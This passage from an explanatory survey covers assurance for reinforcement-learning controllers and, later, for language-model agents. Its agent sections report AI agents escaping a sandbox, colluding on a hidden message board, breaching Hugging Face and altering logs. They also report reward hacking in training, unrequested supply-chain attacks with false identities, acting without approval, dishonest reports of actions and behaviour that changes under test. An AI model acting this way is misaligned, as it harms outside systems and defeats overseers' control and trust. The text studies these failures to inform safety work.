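5. sensors that miss part of the state, and dynamics that change over time
6. rewards that are unclear, combine several aims or have to reflect risk
7. operators who want explanations
8. decisions that have to keep pace with the equipment
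9. long or unknown delays in sensors, actuators or rewards

Limited samples and safety constraints matter most in the cases below. A real system has no separate copy to train on, so every exploratory action has real consequences. The logs of a well-run plant also contain few accidents to learn from. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues propose measuring how much data a method needs to reach a minimum acceptable performance, and counting violations of each constraint separately. They note that operators often take their constraints for granted and never write them down. A fallback controller may take over when a policy breaks a constraint, but they think designers shouldn't rely on it. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) later built the challenges into simulated control tasks so that researchers could test algorithms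 on them.

### Cooling two buildings

A chiller plant cools the water that air-conditions a large building. Fixed rules based on engineers' experience usually determine which machines run and how hard. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane instead used a learned controller called BCOOLER. They tested it at a university and at a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. Its reward was the negative of the energy used.

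The team had no accurate simulator. They had less than a year of records from the old rules, and many settings in those records never changed. Networks trained on the records could predict energy use well from the other measurements while ignoring the settings, so the networks were useless for choosing settings. BCOOLER's own data varied more, but one decision every five minutes gives only 288 samples a day. Three months of alternate days gives about 13,000 decisions, an eighth of the experience allowed in Atari 100K. The building managers expected BCOOLER to match the old rules within a few weeks.

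The team used engineering knowledge to make up for some of the missing data. They chose the inputs for each prediction by hand and wrote tests for the networks, such as checking whether predicted energy use changed as expected when the target water temperature moved by half a degree Fahrenheit.

BCOOLER handled constraints by searching over possible actions. At each decision it drew 100,000 combinations of settings, all within 59 fixed limits on the settings themselves. Several networks then predicted the energy use and 24 further quantities that had to stay within limits. For a quantity with an upper limit u, BCOOLER discarded every combination for which

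μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the networks' average prediction, σ is how much they disagree and α sets the level of caution. If the limit is 8 °C, the average prediction 7.6 and the disagreement 0.3, then α = 1 allows the action and α = 2 rejects it. From the remaining combinations BCOOLER usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar margin. Occasionally it explored.

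BCOOLER returned control to the old rules if no safe action remained, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The building's management system also checked each command and could change it.

BCOOLER could not break the 59 limits on settings, because it chose only from settings within them. The other 24 limits held only if its predictions were right, and networks trained on the same data can all be wrong at once. In one of the tests, BCOOLER kept to those 24 limits about as often as the old rules did. Both controllers sometimes broke limits that turned out to be too tight, which the team had to revise with Trane.

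BCOOLER used 9 per cent less energy than the old rules at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use complex. The comparison matched hours with similar weather and demand, and engineers had tuned the old rules beforehand, so the baseline was fair. However, both tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings were smaller when heat and demand were high. The team had no time to test which parts of the system produced the savings.

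BCOOLER was retrained every day on all the data collected up to that point. The results therefore come from a series of policies operating within fixed limits, and the next policy could be worse than any of those tested.

Luo and colleagues say that BCOOLER's core algorithm resembles the one that already cooled Google's data centres, where demand is steadier. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count the data centres as a confirmed case without a public primary source showing that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. The distinction is small here, since BCOOLER, like predictive control, predicts the results of many actions and picks one.

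### Shaping plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak confines hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so a controller must adjust the magnetic coils quickly and precisely. Conventional systems reconstruct the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements and then correct it with feedback controllers. Degrave and colleagues (*Nature*, 2022) trained a neural network in a simulator to map these measurements directly to coil commands, then ran it on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne.

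The simulator's equations drew on decades of plasma physics, so the team could collect plenty of samples without risking the machine. The remaining risk was that the machine might behave differently from the simulator.

*Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), a follow-up from Google DeepMind and the TCV team, reports that the earlier learned controllers were less accurate than conventional feedback control, left steady errors uncorrected and took a long time to train for each new task. The follow-up reduced shape error by up to 65 per cent in simulation and cut training time for new tasks to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported the simulation results.

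Other groups have taken up the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies it to a larger American tokamak, using a simulator that models the plasma's magnetic field, temperature and density. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites a demonstration on that machine by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, along with work on tokamaks in China and South Korea. Some of the cited work, including a 2026 study of the Chinese tokamak EXL-50U, is still at the simulation stage.

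Successful experiments show that a policy trained in simulation can work on a real machine, but they give much less evidence about how often it would fail. If a controller completed 30 pulses without losing the plasma, the zero-failure bound would still allow a failure rate of one pulse in ten. A research tokamak can tolerate that rate because losing the plasma usually ends only one pulse and the machine's own protection systems stay in place, but a power station would need far stronger evidence of reliability.

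### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and drugs called vasopressors, but disagree about the right balance. In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which learned a dosing policy from hospital records. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients from a Boston database. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. For each block, the policy suggests a dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, the most common vasopressor.

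The policy learned from records without treating any patients, so its first evaluation also had to use records. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* reports that mortality in the validation group was significantly lower among patients whose doctors had given the doses the policy suggested. It cites this as evidence that such systems can greatly improve on human experience.

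The comparison can't support that conclusion on its own, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Suppose 800 mild cases have a 5 per cent death rate and 200 severe cases have a 40 per cent death rate, whatever dose they receive. If doctors give the suggested dose to 90 per cent of the mild cases and 30 per cent of the severe ones, 7.7 per cent of the patients who receive it die, against 27.3 per cent of the rest. An analyst can correct for recorded differences in severity, but not for what a doctor noticed and didn't write down.

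Importance sampling would also run short of matching records. A patient treated for three days receives 18 decisions. If doctors independently agreed with the policy on 80 per cent of them, only 1.8 per cent of patients would have received its doses throughout. At 50 per cent agreement, the share would be about one in 260,000, and the database holds far fewer patients than that. The Markov assumption may also fail, because two patients in the same one of the 750 states may have reached it by very different routes.

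Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, say that learned sepsis policies face a "severe evaluation challenge", both in scoring treatments during learning and in judging the final policy. They propose a reward based on the main causes of death and existing treatment guidelines. They also propose a new way to evaluate policies from records, though even a better estimator would still depend on what the hospital recorded.

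Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and checked how often the AI Clinician's recommendations were hazardous. It made hazardous recommendations less often than doctors in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the other. The team then retrained it with a reward that discouraged hazardous choices. Testing for specific hazards can show that a policy avoids recognised mistakes without having to show that it saves lives.

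None of this evidence comes from a trial that randomly assigned patients to treatment with or without the policy's advice. Researchers have also tested how the suggestions affect doctors' prescriptions, but they used 24 patient scenarios instead of live treatment decisions. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, finds that most AI models for intensive care remain in development or validation. Even systems that only predict sepsis can perform poorly in use. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a widely deployed system that detected 33 per cent of cases in an external evaluation, where 12 per cent of its alerts were correct.

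### Driverless cars

Driving has by far the most evidence from real use. Cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, independently compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Its summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), is based on about 50 million driverless miles and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates.

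| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS) | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

The figures for serious injury or death imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large, so any serious doubt is about how the comparison was made. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82.

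The independent results varied more between cities. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but that sample was small.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites some critics who argue that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. This could explain part of the gap, but it doesn't easily explain why other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often, as IIHS also found. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that combined statistics can obscure unusual situations and minor incidents.

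Deaths are rarer, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to report them separately. Its 271 million miles are still slightly short of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it matches the national human rate. At the latest quarter's pace of about 50 million miles, a single version of the software would need more than 16 months to cover that distance.

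These figures measure the performance of a complete vehicle, including its sensors, its software for recognising other road users and its planning system, in a limited set of cities. They can't show how much of the result, if any, comes from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the highway tests by Feng and colleagues, for example, reinforcement learning controlled the dangerous traffic around the car, not the car itself.

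Waymo treats its crash rates as a check after deployment. Before releasing software, it relies on a safety case, a structured argument that the whole system poses no unreasonable risk. US federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for companies that don't publish their mileage.

### Test aircraft

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has flown machine-learning agents in the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. In 2023 it tested them in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. Developers had trained agents in simulators, partly by reinforcement learning. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take back control.

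Such flights show that a learned policy can control a real aircraft through the manoeuvres tested. Because a safety pilot was ready to intervene, they don't establish how the policy would perform alone. There are also far too few of them to demonstrate the low failure rates required of airliner systems.

### Limits outside the policy

In these cases, engineers relied mainly on limits around the policy rather than on proofs about it. BCOOLER had fixed limits on its settings and could hand control back to the old rules. The tokamak policies learned in a simulator and ran on machines with their own protection. The AI Clinician only makes suggestions, and the experimental aircraft carried pilots. Waymo limits where its cars drive, and its strong statistical evidence is about the whole vehicle. The published case for using these systems doesn't rest on a sample-complexity bound or on formal verification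 of a learned network. Companies may have unpublished analyses, and these cases are too few to establish a general rule.

This differs from Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' advice not to depend on a fallback controller. A fallback works well for cooling because the old rules already run the building acceptably and the temperature changes slowly enough to leave time to switch back to them. A doctor can also override a bad dose, but only after recognising it as bad, and doctors already disagree about the right dose. This may partly explain why a cooling policy has run live while the sepsis policy has not had a comparable test.

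### What European rules ask for

Aviation regulators normally require a developer to trace each function of a system back to a written requirement. This works poorly for a trained network, because its behaviour also depends on the data it was trained on. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for additional evidence. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that developers should define where the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, test normal and extreme cases, and monitor performance after deployment. It also warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough unless that person has a realistic role and the training to take over.

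EASA sorts AI into four levels, from background data analysis (level 0) to advanced automation with little or no real-time human intervention (level 3). In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation that cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that includes reinforcement learning and level 3. An applicant with a learned flight controller therefore has draft guidance but no finished rules.

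The 2025 proposal apparently excludes systems that keep learning in operation, as well as systems whose failure could be catastrophic, according to 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, a blog's guide to the proposal. The guide is a secondary source, and the final rules may differ. If it is right, a flight controller that retrained every day, as BCOOLER did, would fall outside the specifications.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems in many industries to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Providers must include the accuracy levels, and how they measured them, in the instructions for use. The article sets no maximum failure rate and doesn't require a formal proof. For aircraft, these requirements take effect through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

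The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

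Unlike the aviation proposal, the AI Act allows systems that keep learning, under two main conditions. Providers must reduce the risk that biased outputs return as training data and reinforce the bias, which could happen to any controller that learns from its own decisions. They must also describe planned changes in the documents for the first assessment, and any substantial change outside that description requires a new assessment. A provider cannot know in advance which weights a network will learn, so it would probably have to describe the retraining procedure and the limits that every new version must obey.

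## What assurance exists for language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning?

BCOOLER chose 12 settings every five minutes, all within fixed limits. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line or a web browser, and it can write any command that those tools accept. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these agents for tasks that may take hours, and nobody has proved how a large one will behave. As of 2026, the evidence comes from tests, accident investigations, and structured arguments that draw on both.

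### Why the proofs do not carry over

The collision-avoidance networks took five numbers as input, so a range for each number was enough to describe a dangerous situation to a verifier. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and nobody knows how to describe the dangerous ones in a form a verifier can use. Any web page the agent opens during a task also becomes part of its input, so the description would have to cover whatever other people might write.

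A language model usually picks each token at random from probabilities that are all above zero. Without a filter, it therefore has some chance of writing any command, so a proof can't show that it never writes a forbidden one. A proof would instead have to bound the probability of a forbidden command in every context, or cover a filter that checks each command before it runs.

Such a filter must predict what a command will do. The shield on the tile grid had a complete model of the floor, but an agent may use software with undiscovered flaws. The filter also needs a definition of the forbidden outcomes, and harm is as hard to specify here as it was for robots. A rule such as "connect only to the services on this list" is precise enough that compliance can be proved, but an agent could comply and still do harm through a permitted service.

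Even without these problems, large language models are far beyond the size that current verifiers can handle.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI did serious harm through a service they were permitted to use. The company was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to exploit a known software flaw. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents found flaws in that service and used them to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

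OpenAI invited researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

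The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's explanation fits the details better, because within hours of starting the board the agents had worked out how to generate valid answers to their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the scorer would probably have accepted the answers the agents already had.

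The reports also differ on whether the records are reliable. METR found altered tool outputs in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, all of them apparently small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to alter tool outputs affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but any assurance based on transcripts depends on whether those transcripts are reliable.

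METR's investigation had limits too. The team spent six days at OpenAI, could not query the main model involved, and relied on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the material. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report omits nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes.

### What training contributed

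OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it, and received a positive reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed past training and found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the runs that produced the models. In one of those runs, attempts to probe the surrounding systems also increased.

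The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether an agent's misbehaviour comes from particular training runs. OpenAI, the agent's developer, has partly answered this in its own review. Its explanation predicts that the misbehaviour would increase during training, but comparing the run with one that didn't reward the exploits would be a stronger test.

Impossible tasks also contributed. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the message board.

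The incident shows why testing agents one at a time can be misleading. One agent's discovery changed what hundreds of others did, and over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack quickly joined in. The usual bound on a failure rate assumes that episodes are independent, so even a thousand single-agent tests without a failure would not bound the chance of an attack spreading this way.

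Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier warning signs that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not necessary. The monitor worked in that case, but the staff underestimated the problem.

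### What a test rate establishes

Two months later, tests of OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, produced apparently conflicting results. OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions. Its system card for Astra also describes a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The Next Web reported these figures in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

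In these attacks on the software supply chain, the agent tried to reach its target by tampering with code that other people's programs rely on. The attacks took place in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These classifiers are separate programs that block dangerous requests and outputs. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account by the security company Socket of the outside tests in the system card, adds that Astra created false identities. In some runs, Astra asked for permission, received no approval and continued anyway.

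Both sets of results could be right because they concern different situations. A model might behave better on ordinary office tasks and worse when an attack would help it finish a difficult cyber task. The rate of completed attacks also combines two quantities:

P(attack completed) = P(attack attempted) × P(success, given an attempt).

An agent that completes more attacks in a test is more dangerous in that test, but it may not be more inclined to attack. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 42 per cent of runs and succeeded in 15 per cent of those attempts, while Astra attempted one in 36.5 per cent of runs and succeeded in 80 per cent of those attempts. Astra would have completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in only 6.3 per cent, although Astra made fewer attempts.

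Sampling error matters less here. If each model had 48 runs, for example, the two rates would correspond to 14 attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol, with 95 per cent intervals of about 18 to 43 per cent and 2 to 17 per cent. Chance would then be unlikely to explain the difference. But neither interval would apply to customers' use, where tasks differ and the classifiers are on.

The instructions and software around a model can greatly change how often it misbehaves. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use than when it ran without them. The lower rate applies only to that setup, so a customer who replaced the instructions might lose much of the benefit.

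Low failure rates on a large test also leave room for rare failures. Even if all 54,000 simulated tasks had been independent and free of failures, the test would only have put an upper bound of about one in 18,000 on the failure rate.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's sketches of safety arguments for more dangerous future models assume that developers cannot rule out deliberate underperformance on capability tests. The same concern applies to tests of behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and never on those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, only 150 of 3,000 tests can reveal the misbehaviour, and there is a 22 per cent chance that none of them will.

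Some failures appear only in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes letting some employees use a model trained for long tasks. This use revealed failures that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from them. Testing can also cause accidents. AISI had to investigate unsanctioned behaviour on the live internet after an exercise in July that ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks.

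Test results can still justify withholding a model. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was not always honest about which actions it had taken (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It also went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to train the same base model with further reinforcement learning.

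The decision shows that the tests could detect a decline from one version to the next, but not that the earlier version was safe, since a model can do better than its successor and still fail too often.

### Arguments that combine the evidence

A developer must combine such results with facts about containment, monitoring and intended use before deciding whether to proceed. A safety case, like the one Waymo uses for its cars, sets out that reasoning. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that its argument must be defensible and concern a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI systems use safety cases when making decisions about development as well as release.

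For an agent, the top claim might be "this training run will not damage anyone else's systems". The developer divides it into smaller claims, such as "the agent cannot reach the internet" and "someone will stop the run if it does", and attaches evidence to each. A reader can see which claims have weak support, and whether the smaller claims, if true, would establish the top one.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument:

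- The system is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- Control measures would stop it.
- It would behave well even though it could cause one.
- Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

The argument that a model is incapable of serious harm is the easiest to support, since a model that fails simple cyber tasks even with expert help probably can't carry out a major attack. This argument no longer works for Astra in cybersecurity, because OpenAI has determined that Astra models may have critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework.

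Part of a safety case can be a mathematical proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a training method in which AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the better case. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has approximately reached an equilibrium, where neither side can do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
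3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

Only the second claim can naturally be stated as a theorem, and the theorem requires human judges to reward correct answers reliably enough. Developers would have to support the first and third claims with measurements. The fourth is a judgement about the intended use. At an error rate of ε = 0.001, a system that answers a million questions could give 1,000 wrong answers. That may be acceptable if each error does little damage, but not if a single error could disable a hospital.

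Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, criticise how alignment researchers have built safety cases so far. The format of a safety case provides no assurance by itself, because a well-structured argument can rest on a false assumption. A safety case for the July tests could have included the true statement that agents had no direct internet access.

### What OpenAI proposed for training

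On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines called "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not later use of the model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

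The guidelines have three technical parts. Alignment measures aim to avoid rewarding bad behaviour, for example by reviewing training tasks and penalising attempts to exploit them. Containment measures include attacking the developer's own sandboxes with partly trained models to find gaps. Monitoring should detect misaligned actions as they happen and pause a run before it does harm. The table separates what developers can measure from what they must judge.

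| Part of the proposal | Measurement | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | Share of reviewed attempts that earned reward by cheating | Which shortcuts count as cheating |
| Awareness of tests | How often a model recognises a test | The rate at which training must stop |
| Containment | Whether attacking models escape | Whether the attackers were strong enough |
| Monitoring | Share of known bad actions caught, and the delay | Whether new kinds of bad action would look similar |
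| Approval | None of its own | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

None of these parts is a proof. The proposal also includes an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Engineers could formally verify a rule that simple, but the proof would cover only the timer, not whether the monitor raises the alert.

Under the proposal, several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, could each veto a run. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but they still work for a company that loses money when it pauses. Mowshowitz would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He wants any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard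 blocks it. He considers the proposal a large improvement, but doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

The strongest published measurements concern monitoring. OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its expanded monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay is a weak test of how the system would handle new incidents, because OpenAI built the system with the July incident in mind. A real escape in September provides better evidence. A configuration error briefly let a model in training reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

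OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after that escape and resumed on 1 October with no live internet access. Singh also reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that METR and Redwood Research had since found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. These findings are evidence that the new containment still had gaps, although such tests are meant to find them.

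By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company depends heavily on sandboxes during training because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". The company uses several layers of protection so that one can fail without causing an accident. Three layers that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in 1,000 if their failures are independent, but one in ten if they all miss the same actions. A safety case that multiplies such rates therefore needs evidence of independence, which is hard to get when AI models do much of the monitoring and may share weaknesses with the model they monitor.

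OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then proposed a similar requirement for the whole industry. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses an agreed capability limit, as the Greek site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. For the first limit, the evidence would focus on how well people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable.

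The company would define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. An agent can become much better at long tasks without predicting ordinary text any better, so perplexity is a poor measure of what reinforcement learning adds.

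### Guaranteed safe AI

Another proposal would make proof the main source of assurance. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a limit on probability:

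for every environment m that the world model allows, P_m(specification violated) ≤ p.

For the corridor robot, the world model could allow any fault rate from 5 to 12 per cent, and the specification could limit falls to 2 per cent of deliveries. A verifier could prove that "always drive right" meets this limit, because the robot would fall on about 1.8 per cent of deliveries at the highest fault rate. If the range extended to 15 per cent, the proof would no longer hold, because the robot could fall on 3 per cent of deliveries.

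This approach could be applied to a language model without verifying its billions of parameters. The model could write a plan or a small controller, together with a proof that it meets the specification. A much simpler program would check the proof and reject anything that failed. Checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one, so nobody would have to trust the language model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed around these ideas.

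Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that formal verification will not produce strong guarantees about the physical world. Models of human bodies and societies are only rough approximations, and even with perfect rules, predictions would require more detailed data about starting conditions than anyone can collect. A proof about a machine also depends on the machine matching its description, which people would have to confirm by repeated inspection. Dickson doubts that AI will solve these problems in time, because a system able to do so might already be dangerous. Anthropic also considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible.

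Supporters can reply that a world model does not have to be exact, as long as the possibilities it allows include the true behaviour, as the range of fault rates did for the robot. Engineers already use such margins for bridges and aircraft. This is a good answer where experts know the limits of what can happen, but where they don't, it makes agents less useful. In the July incident, a cautious model would have had to allow for unknown flaws in the shared service, which in the worst case could give an agent access to anything the service could reach. The verifier would then have rejected every plan that used the service, including harmless ones, and the agents could not have installed the software they needed.

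The other reply is to prove narrower properties. A specification for a power grid can limit voltages and currents without defining harm in general, although it would not cover an agent that deceived the grid's operators. Ordinary software is also a promising target for proof. In 2009, Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its formal specification, assuming that the hardware and a few other components work correctly. A sandbox built on such a kernel could give much stronger assurance that agents stay isolated from one another, provided they do not also share an unverified service.
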